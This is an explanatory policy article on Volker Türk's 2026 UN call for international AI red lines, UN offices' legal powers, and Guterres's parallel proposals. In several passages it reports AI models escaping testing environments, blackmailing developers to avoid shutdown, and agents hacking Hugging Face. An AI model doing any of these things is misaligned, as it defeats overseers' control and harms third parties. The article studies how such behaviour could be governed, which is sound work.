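# Türk's 2026 call for international AI red lines, and how the UN could turn it into binding rules

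## The UN offices and legal terms behind the call

In a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described advanced AI as a possible existential risk to humanity, meaning a threat to its survival. In the same statement, *HRC 63* (2026), he asked the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, which are limits that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, must never cross, whatever the expected benefit.

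States have to turn such a limit into law, because neither Türk nor the Council can. The UN offices involved can mostly only ask, advise, convene meetings and criticise.

### The High Commissioner

The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit, created Türk's post on 20 December 1993 and set out its powers in the founding resolution, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). He is the UN official with principal responsibility for human rights and works under the authority of the Secretary-General. He holds a dialogue with all governments, makes recommendations to the UN's human rights bodies and reports on his work every year. He may also give a state advice and technical help, but only if that state asks. In all of this he must respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states.

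The resolution gives Türk no power to legislate, give orders to a government or a company, or inspect a site without permission. His September speech gives a fair idea of what he can do instead. He called for Venezuela to give his team immediate access to all places of detention, since he could not send inspectors without its consent. He urged China to follow up on his office's earlier recommendations. He promised to expose the "shadow players" whose business interests fuel wars, and said he would write to AI companies. Public naming is the closest thing he has to a sanction. The resolution has no procedure for companies, so an AI developer that receives his letter has no duty under it to reply or to let his staff examine a model.

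Appeals from this office have nonetheless had effects before. In 2019 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a ban on any AI system that could not meet international human rights standards. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* credits her call with influencing the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). This is perhaps the best precedent for Türk's call, although the Recommendation is not binding.

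### The Council, the Assembly and the Secretary-General

Türk addresses the Human Rights Council because it replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006 and took over that body's dealings with his office. The Council's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), provides for 47 member states, which the Assembly elects by secret ballot for three-year terms. The Council reviews the human rights record of every UN member in turn and makes recommendations on violations. The Better World Campaign (2025), an American group that promotes US support for the UN, explains that the Council can also set up commissions of inquiry and appoint experts to investigate urgent issues.

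Council resolutions are not legally binding. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which trains activists to work with the Council, tells them this, but also advises them that a vote in favour is a public commitment they can hold a state to afterwards. The Council's most useful function for red lines is probably its less familiar power to recommend to the General Assembly how international human rights law should develop. It could therefore ask the Assembly to begin work on an AI treaty, though it could not impose one.

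The United States, the largest host of AI companies, had no seat on the Council when Türk spoke. Its last term ended in 2024. Farge reported in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that the US administration disengaged from the Council in 2025, accusing it of anti-Israeli bias.

The General Assembly has a wider membership and remit, but hardly more power to compel states. Each state has one vote. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations about it, and Article 13 directs it to encourage the development of international law. According to the United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024), the Charter reserves mandatory, coercive powers for the Security Council and the International Court of Justice. A few Assembly decisions do bind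 members, but a rule about AI would not be one of them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the binding decisions as those on the UN's regular budget, certain elections, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members.

The General Assembly can commission studies, give states a place to negotiate and create new bodies. In 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting.

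The Secretary-General, António Guterres until the end of December 2026, runs the staff that serves these bodies. The United Nations Charter calls him the organization's "chief administrative officer". He carries out the tasks that the Assembly and the other main organs give him, and he reports to the Assembly every year. His one notable political power comes from Article 99, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council then decides whether and how to act, and the United States and China each hold a veto there. Guterres made his own call for AI red lines in July 2026, two months before Türk. Both held prominent offices, but neither could oblige any state to agree.

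### Türk's second term

The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the General Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Guterres asked the Assembly on 17 July 2026 to renew Türk's appointment (Ultes, 2026, *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk*), and the vote took place a week later. The United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights* records 144 states in favour, 10 against and 13 abstentions. The other 26 of the 193 member states were absent.

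The ten were the United States, Russia, Israel, Argentina, North Korea, Nicaragua, Trinidad and Tobago, and the military-run Sahel states of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso. The United States and Russia had each tried to block a full term before the main vote. The United States moved to postpone the decision, complaining of too little time for consultation, and lost by 63 votes to 27, with 47 abstentions. Russia proposed extending Türk's term by only 81 days, to the end of 2026, so that the next Secretary-General could choose. It lost by 71 votes to 19, with 52 abstentions.

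Only 71 states, well under half of the membership, voted against the Russian proposal for a shorter term, though Reuters' *UN assembly approves four-year extension in mandate of rights chief* (2026) described this as a large majority of the Assembly. At least 73 of the 144 states that later backed Türk had not voted against the proposal. Some of them may have wanted more time, but the final tally probably overstates how firmly states support him.

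Reuters reported that opposition to Türk stemmed from his criticism of Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and from his calls for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody. In the UN's account of the debate, other objections concerned haste and favouritism. None of this was about AI, but the result affects what he can do about it. The US representative warned that his government would reassess its "engagement, participation, and funding". CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief*, an analysis from a global alliance of civil society groups, reports that the loss of US money had already forced staff cuts at Türk's office. He has made AI a priority while his staff is shrinking and while the US, whose companies he most needs to influence, is hostile to him.

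China and the European Union voted for Türk. South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips depend on, abstained. These votes are weak evidence of how the same states would vote on AI. Despite China's support, Türk criticised its conduct in Xinjiang and Tibet in the September speech.

That speech was his first to the Council since the vote and came five weeks before his new term began on 12 October. If he completes that term in October 2030, he will be the first High Commissioner to serve two full terms. CIVICUS Lens contrasts him with Mary Robinson, an earlier High Commissioner who wanted to stay on but received only one extra year after strong US resistance to her positions. Türk cannot seek a third term, so he no longer needs states' votes, though he still needs their funding.

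### Treaties, resolutions and pledges

A text is binding if it creates a legal duty for the states that have accepted it. States negotiate the wording of a treaty, then each decides whether to join, and the treaty binds only those that do. A UN resolution is a decision adopted by a body such as the Assembly or the Council, and it usually creates no legal duty. In a voluntary pledge, a company or government announces what it intends to do but remains legally free to do otherwise.

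All three already exist for AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), gives examples of each. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. The UNESCO text that followed Bachelet's appeal has roughly the standing of a resolution, because states adopted it and it makes recommendations. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 20 technology organisations signed a pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

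Legal force alone is a poor way to rank these. A treaty would not bind the United States or China, the main host states, if both declined to join it, while a pledge that their leading companies kept would change how those companies build AI. But a company under commercial pressure can drop a pledge when it matters most, which is the main reason for wanting binding rules.

Treaties are also limited because they ordinarily place duties on states, while private companies build most advanced AI. A state that joined a red-lines treaty would have to pass and enforce its own law against the companies on its territory. The UN does have a standard addressed directly to businesses, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Its central idea is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing duty to find, prevent and account for the harm its work does to human rights. For an AI developer,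 that would mean asking before release whom a model could hurt, acting on the answer, and repeating the process as people find new uses for the model.

The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and due diligence is a legal obligation only where a state has written it into its own law. The UN still uses the principles to judge what companies do. GCHRAGD's *Human Rights Situation in Palestine and Other Occupied Arab Territories* (2025), a briefing from a Geneva human rights centre, describes a UN report that drew its method from the principles to assess companies' involvement in Israeli settlements, including through surveillance. Türk's office could examine AI companies in a similar way without a new treaty, but its findings would come after the harm that a red line is supposed to prevent.

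### Three kinds of red line

People who call for AI red lines often mean different things by the term, and the definition determines who must obey the rule and how anyone could tell if it was broken.

A prohibited use is a red line on what people do with AI. The usual example is social scoring, where the software may be ordinary and the wrong lies in what a government does with it. A prohibited behaviour is a red line on what an AI system itself does, such as leaving, without permission, the closed computer system where developers test it before release. A prohibited capability is a red line on what a system is able to do, whether or not it has ever done it, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon.

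The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council contributed, explains why human uses of AI and the behaviour of AI systems need different rules. The law usually deals with human misconduct by punishing it afterwards, and a ban on a use can work that way. Rules for machines can also be design requirements that a manufacturer must meet before sale, as with aircraft. The paper's example is surveillance. The EU's AI Act limits use by restricting how people may use AI for video surveillance. A limit on behaviour would be a rule that an AI agent must never improperly watch someone through a webcam, even when this would help it complete a legitimate task for its user. The developer has to build that limit into the system.

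Their scheme has no separate place for capabilities. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a summary of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, names all three. Participants discussed a limit on capabilities, under which advanced AI systems open to the public must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material. The OECD post also has a red line against such material but classes it as a use, so the offence is creating and using the images, even if a system is technically capable of producing them. If a company released an image generator that could make this material and no user had yet tried, the company would comply with the OECD red line but break the rule discussed in London.

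Even careful writers mix up these categories. The OECD post sets out to separate uses from behaviours, but gives as an example of a behavioural red line that AI systems must be "unable to conduct public surveillance". Read literally, this bans a capability, which is far more demanding than banning a behaviour, since almost any system that can interpret video could be used for surveillance. Türk makes a similar shift in his speech. His two examples, AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, are both behaviours, but he concluded from them that such AI is "too powerful", which is a judgement about capability.

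Most of this argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model today may be unremarkable in two years, so a rule written for "frontier AI" covers a changing set of systems unless its drafters set a measurable threshold. Türk addressed his request to host states and supply-chain states. Host states are the countries where companies developing frontier AI are based, chiefly the United States and China. Supply-chain states provide what those companies need, such as chips, chip-making machines or data centres.

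## What Türk asked states and companies to do

Türk made his requests on AI in his speech of 7 September 2026, an open letter a week later, and remarks at the RightsX summit in Geneva on 19 November. He asked for red lines in the speech but did not say what they should be. His requests in the letter were more concrete, but they were more about how governments should regulate AI companies than about what AI must never do.

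AI took up roughly a tenth of Türk's half-hour speech, which dealt mainly with wars, repression and discrimination. He introduced the red lines with the words "at a minimum", so he saw them as the least that governments should do. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprint of a UN News report, reports that in the letter he asked host states for three kinds of regulation. *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an account by the news agency AFP, adds an appeal to states and companies to act through "multilateral fora", meaning bodies where many countries negotiate. *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November he mostly repeated his call for regulation based on human rights.

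| Who should act | What Türk asked for | Where | How precise the request is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host states and supply-chain states | Agree on red lines | Speech | Identifies the states, but no line, forum, deadline or legal form |
| Not specified | Independent verification | Speech | No verifier, and no list of what to verify |
| Companies | Much stronger collaboration on security | Speech | No example of what to do together |
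| Companies | Steps within their control to reduce risks | Speech | No steps listed |
| All states (implied) | A ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement | Speech | Clear about what to ban, less so about how much involvement is enough |
| Governments and companies (implied) | Attention to AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment | Speech | A general aim |
| Host states | A duty on companies to report serious incidents | Letter | A definite duty; press accounts give no definition of "serious" |
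| Host states | Verification of AI capabilities | Letter | A definite task; press accounts give no capabilities or tests |
| Host states | Mandatory human rights due diligence | Letter | The most precise, because a UN standard already describes the process |
| The United States and China | Alignment of their approaches | Letter | Names both countries, but no common rule |
| All states and companies | Work through multilateral bodies on frontier AI | Letter | No particular body |
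| Companies | Effective safeguards, and use of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in training | November remarks | Names a text, but not how to train a model on it |

### Red lines without a list

Türk asked governments to agree on red lines but did not say what form the agreement should take. They could negotiate a treaty, issue a joint declaration with no legal force, or pass matching bans in their own laws. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, had asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to have an independent body enforce them, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) recalls. Türk set no deadline and did not repeat the demand that the limits be binding. With less than four months of the year left, he may have thought the campaign's deadline was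 already too soon to meet.

He also did not say where the talks should take place. He welcomed the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel as recent progress, but asked neither to work on red lines. Countries were bringing competing AI proposals to the Human Rights Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), but he endorsed none of them in the speech.

He was more definite about who should agree, singling out the countries that host AI and "those involved in its supply chains". A UN official would normally address such an appeal to all member states. Türk did not explain his choice, but the most likely reason is that this smaller group could enforce a limit. A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, using chips and machines from a few others, so these states could refuse to supply a developer that broke the limit. But most UN members would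 then have no part in setting limits on a risk that affects them too. In the letter he also urged member states in general to build consensus through multilateral institutions, which suggests that he did not want the smaller group to decide alone.

Türk came closest to setting a threshold in his sentence on AI that escapes testing or blackmails its developers, which The Next Web treats as a capability threshold. It would work badly as one, because a developer would learn that a model had crossed it only after the model had escaped or made its threat. Türk also did not say what should happen next. A government could make the company retrain the model, keep it off the market or delete it, and the costs would differ enormously. The sentence makes more sense as an example of what worries him than as a draft rule.

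The only thing Türk asked states to prohibit outright was weapons "that can take lives without human involvement". He joined calls for their urgent prohibition while discussing the war in Ukraine. He said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous drones launched by Russia had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too. States discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks, and he did not connect this ban with the red lines he requested later in the speech. The ban gives governments a rough idea of what he wants them to give up, which the request for red lines does less well. Drafters would still have to decide whether a soldier who launches a drone and lets it pick its own target counts as involved.

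### Verification, incident reports and due diligence

In the letter, Türk called voluntary self-regulation by frontier AI companies "nowhere near sufficient". He therefore asked the states that host these companies to verify what AI can do, and to require companies by law to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that models of theirs had broken out of testing environments. A legal duty to report incidents would make such disclosures routine and would also cover companies that preferred to keep quiet. The reports' usefulness would depend on which incidents count as serious, how soon a company must report one, and whether anyone beyond its own government sees the report. Neither Global Issues nor The New Indian Express gives these details from the letter.

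Türk had already asked for verification in the speech, but he did not say who should verify what. Under the letter's proposal, host states would verify AI capabilities. For example, a government institute might test a model before release to see whether it could break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon. That institute would be independent of the company but not of the state. If the United States tested American models and China tested Chinese ones, neither would have much reason to trust the other's results, so red lines agreed between them would need some further check. Even national testing could meet opposition, since The Next Web describes independent verification as the part the industry has most consistently resisted.

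Türk's request to companies is also unclear. In the speech he asked for much stronger "collaboration on security" within the industry. Security usually means protecting models from theft and tampering, and in that case rivals would warn each other about attacks. If he also meant safety, they would have to share what they learn about dangerous behaviour in their own models, which is more awkward commercially. He had just asked for guarantees on both safety and security, so he may not have intended a sharp distinction.

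A legislature could probably act soonest on mandatory due diligence, because the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights already describe the process. According to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*, Türk had earlier told a conference of national human rights institutions that they should advocate "mandatory human rights due diligence" in the design, development and deployment of AI. His office had also presented a report in 2025, summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, on how technology companies and states could apply the Guiding Principles to AI.

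Due diligence leaves much to the company's own judgement of how far to go, while a red line removes that judgement. A developer could carefully assess a risky model, conclude that its benefits justified releasing it, and still satisfy a weakly drafted due diligence law.

Türk's request to the United States and China had a narrower purpose. He wrote that the two countries, whose companies he placed "at the forefront" of frontier AI, should align their approaches so that competition between them does not cause a "race to the bottom". The worry is that each government will avoid strict rules for fear of giving the other an advantage. The two governments can align by passing similar laws without signing a treaty, which makes alignment easier to achieve than formally agreed red lines but also easier to abandon.

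Türk's letter made clearer who should act first and what they should require of companies, but the red lines remained as vague as before. Neither UN News nor AFP mentions red lines, a deadline or a treaty in its account of the letter. AFP quotes Türk asking states and companies to "chart a path for action", which is a request to begin a process.

### The legal case for state duties

Türk wrote that the few states hosting leading frontier AI companies have a "particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. His office had set out the legal argument for such duties three months earlier, in a report on states' human rights obligations from an AI system's design through its use. The report was published on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The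 UN Human Rights Council had requested it in a July 2025 resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which it adopted without a vote.

The report is about due diligence as a duty of states. International law has long expected a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm others. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that the lawyers in Türk's office traced this duty to two classic cases in which states were held responsible for harm they did not themselves inflict. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because it must have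 known about the mines and had given no warning.

The parallel with AI is fairly close. A model that escaped from a developer's computers could do damage in any country, much as the smelter's fumes crossed a border, and the host state would be the government best placed to prevent it.

The duty applies once a state knows, or ought to know, that harm is foreseeable. Türk's office argues that researchers have already documented biased algorithms, discriminatory outcomes and automation errors, so a state that does nothing cannot credibly claim surprise. It also argues that states should take more care because AI is difficult to oversee. The systems are opaque, especially when several AI agents interact, and a small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. They also depend on large amounts of personal data. Because their supply chains cross so many borders, often no single state oversees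 the whole, and foreseeable abuses, such as the exploitation of workers who label training data, can escape effective regulation.

Several of the office's earlier recommendations resemble the letter's requests. States must regulate private developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as organisations that use AI, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In higher-risk settings, regulators should have powers to investigate, enforce the rules and require independent audits. CADE Project's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* adds that companies along the supply chain should face due diligence requirements. García Salamanca writes that the office also presents cooperation between states as an obligation, partly to prevent regulatory havens. Türk's appeal to Washington and Beijing follows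 the same reasoning.

The office found that many countries require public authorities to assess how their actions affect human rights but have no binding standards for buying AI from private companies. It recommends independent assessments and contractual safeguards for these purchases. A government could impose these requirements on its suppliers sooner than it could negotiate a treaty, but they would not apply to developers that sell nothing to the state.

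The report comes closest to red lines when it invokes the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. If a state cannot adequately assess or reduce the risk of an AI system in a sensitive area, it may have to not use the system or prohibit its use altogether. García Salamanca infers that this effectively shifts the burden of proof, so that the state would have to show that deployment was safe instead of the people affected having to prove that harm had already occurred.

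This argument works well for prohibited uses, because governments themselves decide how to use AI in the areas the office lists (policing, border control, migration, welfare and the armed forces). It is a weaker basis for limits on AI that escapes or resists shutdown. It could be extended to cover them, since after the breakouts that the companies announced, a host state could hardly call another escape unforeseeable, and a serious enough one would threaten the right to life. But experts disagree far more about catastrophe than about biased software, and a government that doubts the risk will also doubt that it has a duty to prevent it. States also dispute how far their human rights obligations extend to people outside their territory, who could be most of the victims.

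The argument also rests on weak legal authority. For its modern statement of the duty, the office relied heavily on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. The court described "enhanced" due diligence, with forward-looking assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring and access to a remedy. Türk's office applies that standard directly to AI, but the court has no jurisdiction over China, and the United States never ratified the human rights convention that the court applies. The office's report is an interpretation of the law and is not binding. García Salamanca also notes that the report proposes no way to enforce the duties against a state that lacks the will or skill to fulfil them, and that it ends by recommending that states use the advisory services of Türk's office.

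If the office is right about the law, host states already have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm from AI and need not wait for a treaty. Red lines would still be useful, because a general duty of care does not set specific limits for developers.

### From bias to existential risk

Türk's earlier statements on AI concerned more familiar harms. At a UN forum on digital policy in July 2025, he called human rights a "blueprint for action" and connected them to disinformation, data protection, hate speech and biased algorithms (UN News, 2025). That November, he warned that human rights could be "the first casualty" when powerful technology companies introduce products such as generative AI, which can manipulate and distract people. He wanted independent oversight to keep pace with innovation (UN News, 2025) and criticised governments for weakening laws that require companies to respect human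 rights.

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Türk warned that AI without urgent guardrails risked deepening inequality, amplifying bias and causing real-world harm (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*). Seven months later, he put existential risk first and said that "we also need to consider" AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

Türk did not explain the change, but events in the AI industry probably account for much of it. He attributed the existential concern to "industry insiders" and offered no technical evidence. Farge reported that after the speech, a spokeswoman for his office cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, and said it suggested that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Türk had further reason for concern by the time of the letter, because Jacob Coxon, a researcher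 at Anthropic, had resigned six days earlier and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

It is less clear what Türk himself means by "existential", which he did not explain in the speech. The spokeswoman spoke of disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) adds communications. Such disruption could be disastrous without threatening humanity's survival. In the letter he used the word even more broadly, writing of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". In November he imagined AI, acting alone or "in the wrong hands", shutting down essential services for a whole community or even a country.

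The choice of red lines depends on which of these Türk has in mind. Limits meant to prevent human extinction might apply only to a few frontier systems. Limits to protect power grids and elections would cover more companies and much more ordinary software, and would have to address human attackers as well as AI that acts on its own.

All of these statements are concerned with power. In India he described the impact of AI as ultimately a question of power. In September he complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over it. At the RightsX summit he said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and asked who decides what risks of civilisational collapse humanity takes. This helps explain why he can welcome safety proposals from AI companies and still insist on regulation. Even if the companies made good decisions, he would object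 that nobody had given them the authority to decide for everyone else.

In his November remarks, Türk still raised his older concerns alongside existential risk. He warned that biased algorithms could reproduce injustice on an industrial scale, and complained that the world still had no common rules "to pace or steer AI development". Rules on pace would go further than red lines because they would also govern how fast companies advance. Türk did not develop the idea into a request, at least in Kitson's account. He did suggest training AI with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN's 1948 founding statement of rights, as its "task". Anthropic had already drawn on the Declaration in the principles it published for its Claude models in 2023. The Declaration's articles are broad, however, and a developer would have to turn them into much narrower rules before testing whether a model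 complied with them.

### Responses from companies and governments

Türk named no AI company in the speech, according to the transcript, and Gizmodo noted that he named no executives either. Some press reports wrongly said otherwise. The Next Web wrote that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and The News International's *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants* (2026) added Google. The mistake may have come from a Reuters report, a version of which appears in Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Reuters reported that Türk spoke of a handful of men "without naming any", then added its own list of leading AI companies: Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

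The Next Web argued that Türk's office could name the companies and had done so. Naming companies is the closest thing he has to a sanction, but he named none in the speech. AFP reported that he sent the letter to countries and AI developers, but neither AFP nor UN News lists the recipients.

No company or government appears to have published a reply to the letter. The agreement from leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI mentioned in the UN News report was with an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published two days earlier, not with the letter. In it, Amodei called for developers to take the time that safeguards require. Türk also welcomed the proposal, but added that governments must urgently regulate. At the RightsX summit two months later, Türk said he had written to the frontier companies to urge effective safeguards "before it is too late". Kitson's report of his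 remarks mentions no answer from them.

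## What Guterres asked for in July 2026

António Guterres called for AI red lines two months before Türk, but his apply to decisions about people, such as a prison sentence or a medical treatment, which he wants humans to make. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the official text of his speech in Geneva on 6 July 2026, lists red lines as one of four priorities for governing AI, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. Türk's main worry, AI that escapes its developers' control, would fall under safety, where Guterres asked for common standards instead of prohibitions.

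He based the priorities on three warnings he drew from the first report of the UN's Scientific Panel. One was about speed: AI reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15, and it now writes code and acts online with less and less human oversight. The others were that a few companies and countries control the most advanced systems, and that machine-made lies can now be as persuasive as the truth. While discussing speed, he said that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", but he did not say which lines he meant. That was the closest he came that day to Türk's concern.

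### Safety standards for frontier AI

Guterres asked countries for "common baselines for frontier systems", common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a shared resolve that any system with global reach must meet standards the whole world can trust. His argument was partly economic. Unless countries agree on how to test a system and who is responsible for it, companies face incompatible rules that cost more and protect nobody. Agreement would also make a model that passes in one country safer for the next country that uses it.

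A baseline is a weaker limit than a red line, because a developer that meets it may go ahead. For example, a baseline could require every developer to test whether a new model can break out of its testing environment, while a red line would forbid the release of any model that did. The two can overlap if failing the test bars release, but Guterres did not say what should happen to a system that fails, who should run the tests or how high the baselines should be. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Regulators in those industries can refuse to license a product, so he may have meant something stricter than "baselines" suggests.

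### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The most specific limits in the speech are in the AI Child Safety Pledge, which Guterres announced as part of his safety priority. It has three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

1. Companies must test the system specifically for its safety with children, under independent oversight, before they deploy it.
2. Companies must not let their AI generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove any such images.
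3. If a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and put the child in touch with a person who can help.

Outside researchers could test the third rule fairly easily by writing conversations in which an apparent child mentions self-harm, running them many times, and counting how often the system stops and refers the child to a person. They would first have to decide what counts as a sign of distress and how the system should know it is talking to a child. The second rule is clearer, since a single image is a breach. The first rule is a condition for release, and a regulator could check whether a company had done the tests, although the pledge sets no pass mark.

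The pledge's first rule would require independent oversight of much of the AI industry, because children can use almost any public chatbot, including those that run on frontier models.

Campaigners had urged governments to go further. According to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, the children's rights charity and more than 120 organisations and experts called on governments to prohibit manipulative practices and to require proof that AI systems likely to affect children are safe before launch. Guterres adopted the idea of proof, but only as a pledge. None of his three rules prohibits manipulative design, though he complained in the speech about machines that pose as children's friends.

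Guterres named no signatories on 6 July, and the UN does not appear to have published a list since. It is also unclear who is supposed to sign. The rules are addressed to companies, but Johnson wrote in the UN News report *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres wanted nations to adopt the pledge. A children's rights coalition launched on 7 July, and UN News reported that its members had committed to giving children a say in how companies design and oversee AI, but that commitment is separate from the pledge.

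The Paris Call, a set of AI safety commitments that French president Emmanuel Macron promoted in November, has attracted more named supporters. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories and says they promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres attached no such reward or penalty to the Child Safety Pledge.

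### Red lines on who decides

Guterres gave his second priority, red lines, only a few sentences. He said AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination. He added that "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer" in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing.

Guterres's red lines mostly prohibit particular uses of AI. A court that let software choose prison sentences would cross his line even if the software worked perfectly and its developer had done nothing wrong. His line doesn't cover a model that breaks out of its testing environment, however dangerous the model is. Türk's examples, escape and blackmail, are behaviours of the model itself, and they would be just as alarming if no court or police force ever used AI.

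The sentence about dignity and discrimination fits this category less neatly, because it prohibits an effect. A recruitment system can entrench discrimination without anyone choosing to use it that way, and drafters would have to define how much bias is too much. The rule on human decisions is more practical, but a judge who approved every recommendation within seconds would still formally be deciding. Guterres's addition that humans must "answer" for the decision helps, because a judge who may have to defend a decision has a reason to examine it.

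Oddly, Türk, the UN's human rights chief, illustrated his red lines with runaway AI, while Guterres, whose remit includes peace and security, confined his to human rights. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Türk's office had covered policing and welfare in its June report. Events over the summer may also have contributed, because Guterres sounded much more like Türk by September.

### Capacity and transparency

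The other two priorities would not prohibit anything. On capacity, Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and public investment in AI for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. (Johnson's report mistakenly gives the private figure as $500 trillion.) More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share knowledge and training. Guterres also promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power.

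A country without skilled testers or enough computing power cannot check for itself whether a frontier model crosses a red line, so it would have to take the word of the developer or the host state.

The transparency Guterres asked for concerned AI's environmental impact. He wanted every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to commit to running all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030, the only demand in the speech with a date. He did not ask companies to disclose test results or dangerous incidents, which would have been more useful for enforcing a limit on frontier AI. Türk later addressed part of this omission with his proposal on incident reports.

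### The one demand for a legal ban

The only ban in international law that Guterres demanded was on autonomous weapons, which he called "killer robots". He raised them separately from his four priorities because the Global Dialogue deals with civilian AI. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reports that military AI remained his greatest concern. The official text is more ambiguous. He called autonomous weapons his "main concern" just after mentioning AI on the battlefield, so he may have been comparing them only with other military uses of AI.

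Türk wants the same ban but worded it differently. He objected to weapons that kill without human "involvement", while Guterres objected to machines that select a target and take a life without human "control and judgment". Guterres's wording is stricter, because a soldier who leaves a drone to find its own target could count as involved without having judged whether that particular person should die.

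Guterres did not specify a legal form for his civilian red lines. The setting may explain this, since the Dialogue was "not intended to forge a treaty", according to GDN Online. States were already discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere, so he could demand a ban on them without proposing a new negotiation.

### Shanghai, New York and Bridgetown

Eleven days later, Guterres spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, in one of the two main host states. His speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), listed three priorities: capacity, safety and sustainability. Capacity was now first, and red lines were no longer on the list. He kept parts of them under safety, where he said that human rights must be protected and that humans must keep control over "every life-and-death decision". This is narrower than what he had asked for in Geneva,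 because a judge's decision to refuse bail is high-stakes but rarely a matter of life and death. He repeated the demand for proof of safety before AI reaches children, and asked for common approaches to testing, but did not mention baselines for frontier systems or a ban on autonomous weapons.

He also called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and said that developing countries needed open models they could adapt. Open models spread the benefits of AI more widely, but they also make some red lines harder to enforce, because a developer cannot recall every downloaded copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Guterres did not discuss this conflict between his first two priorities.

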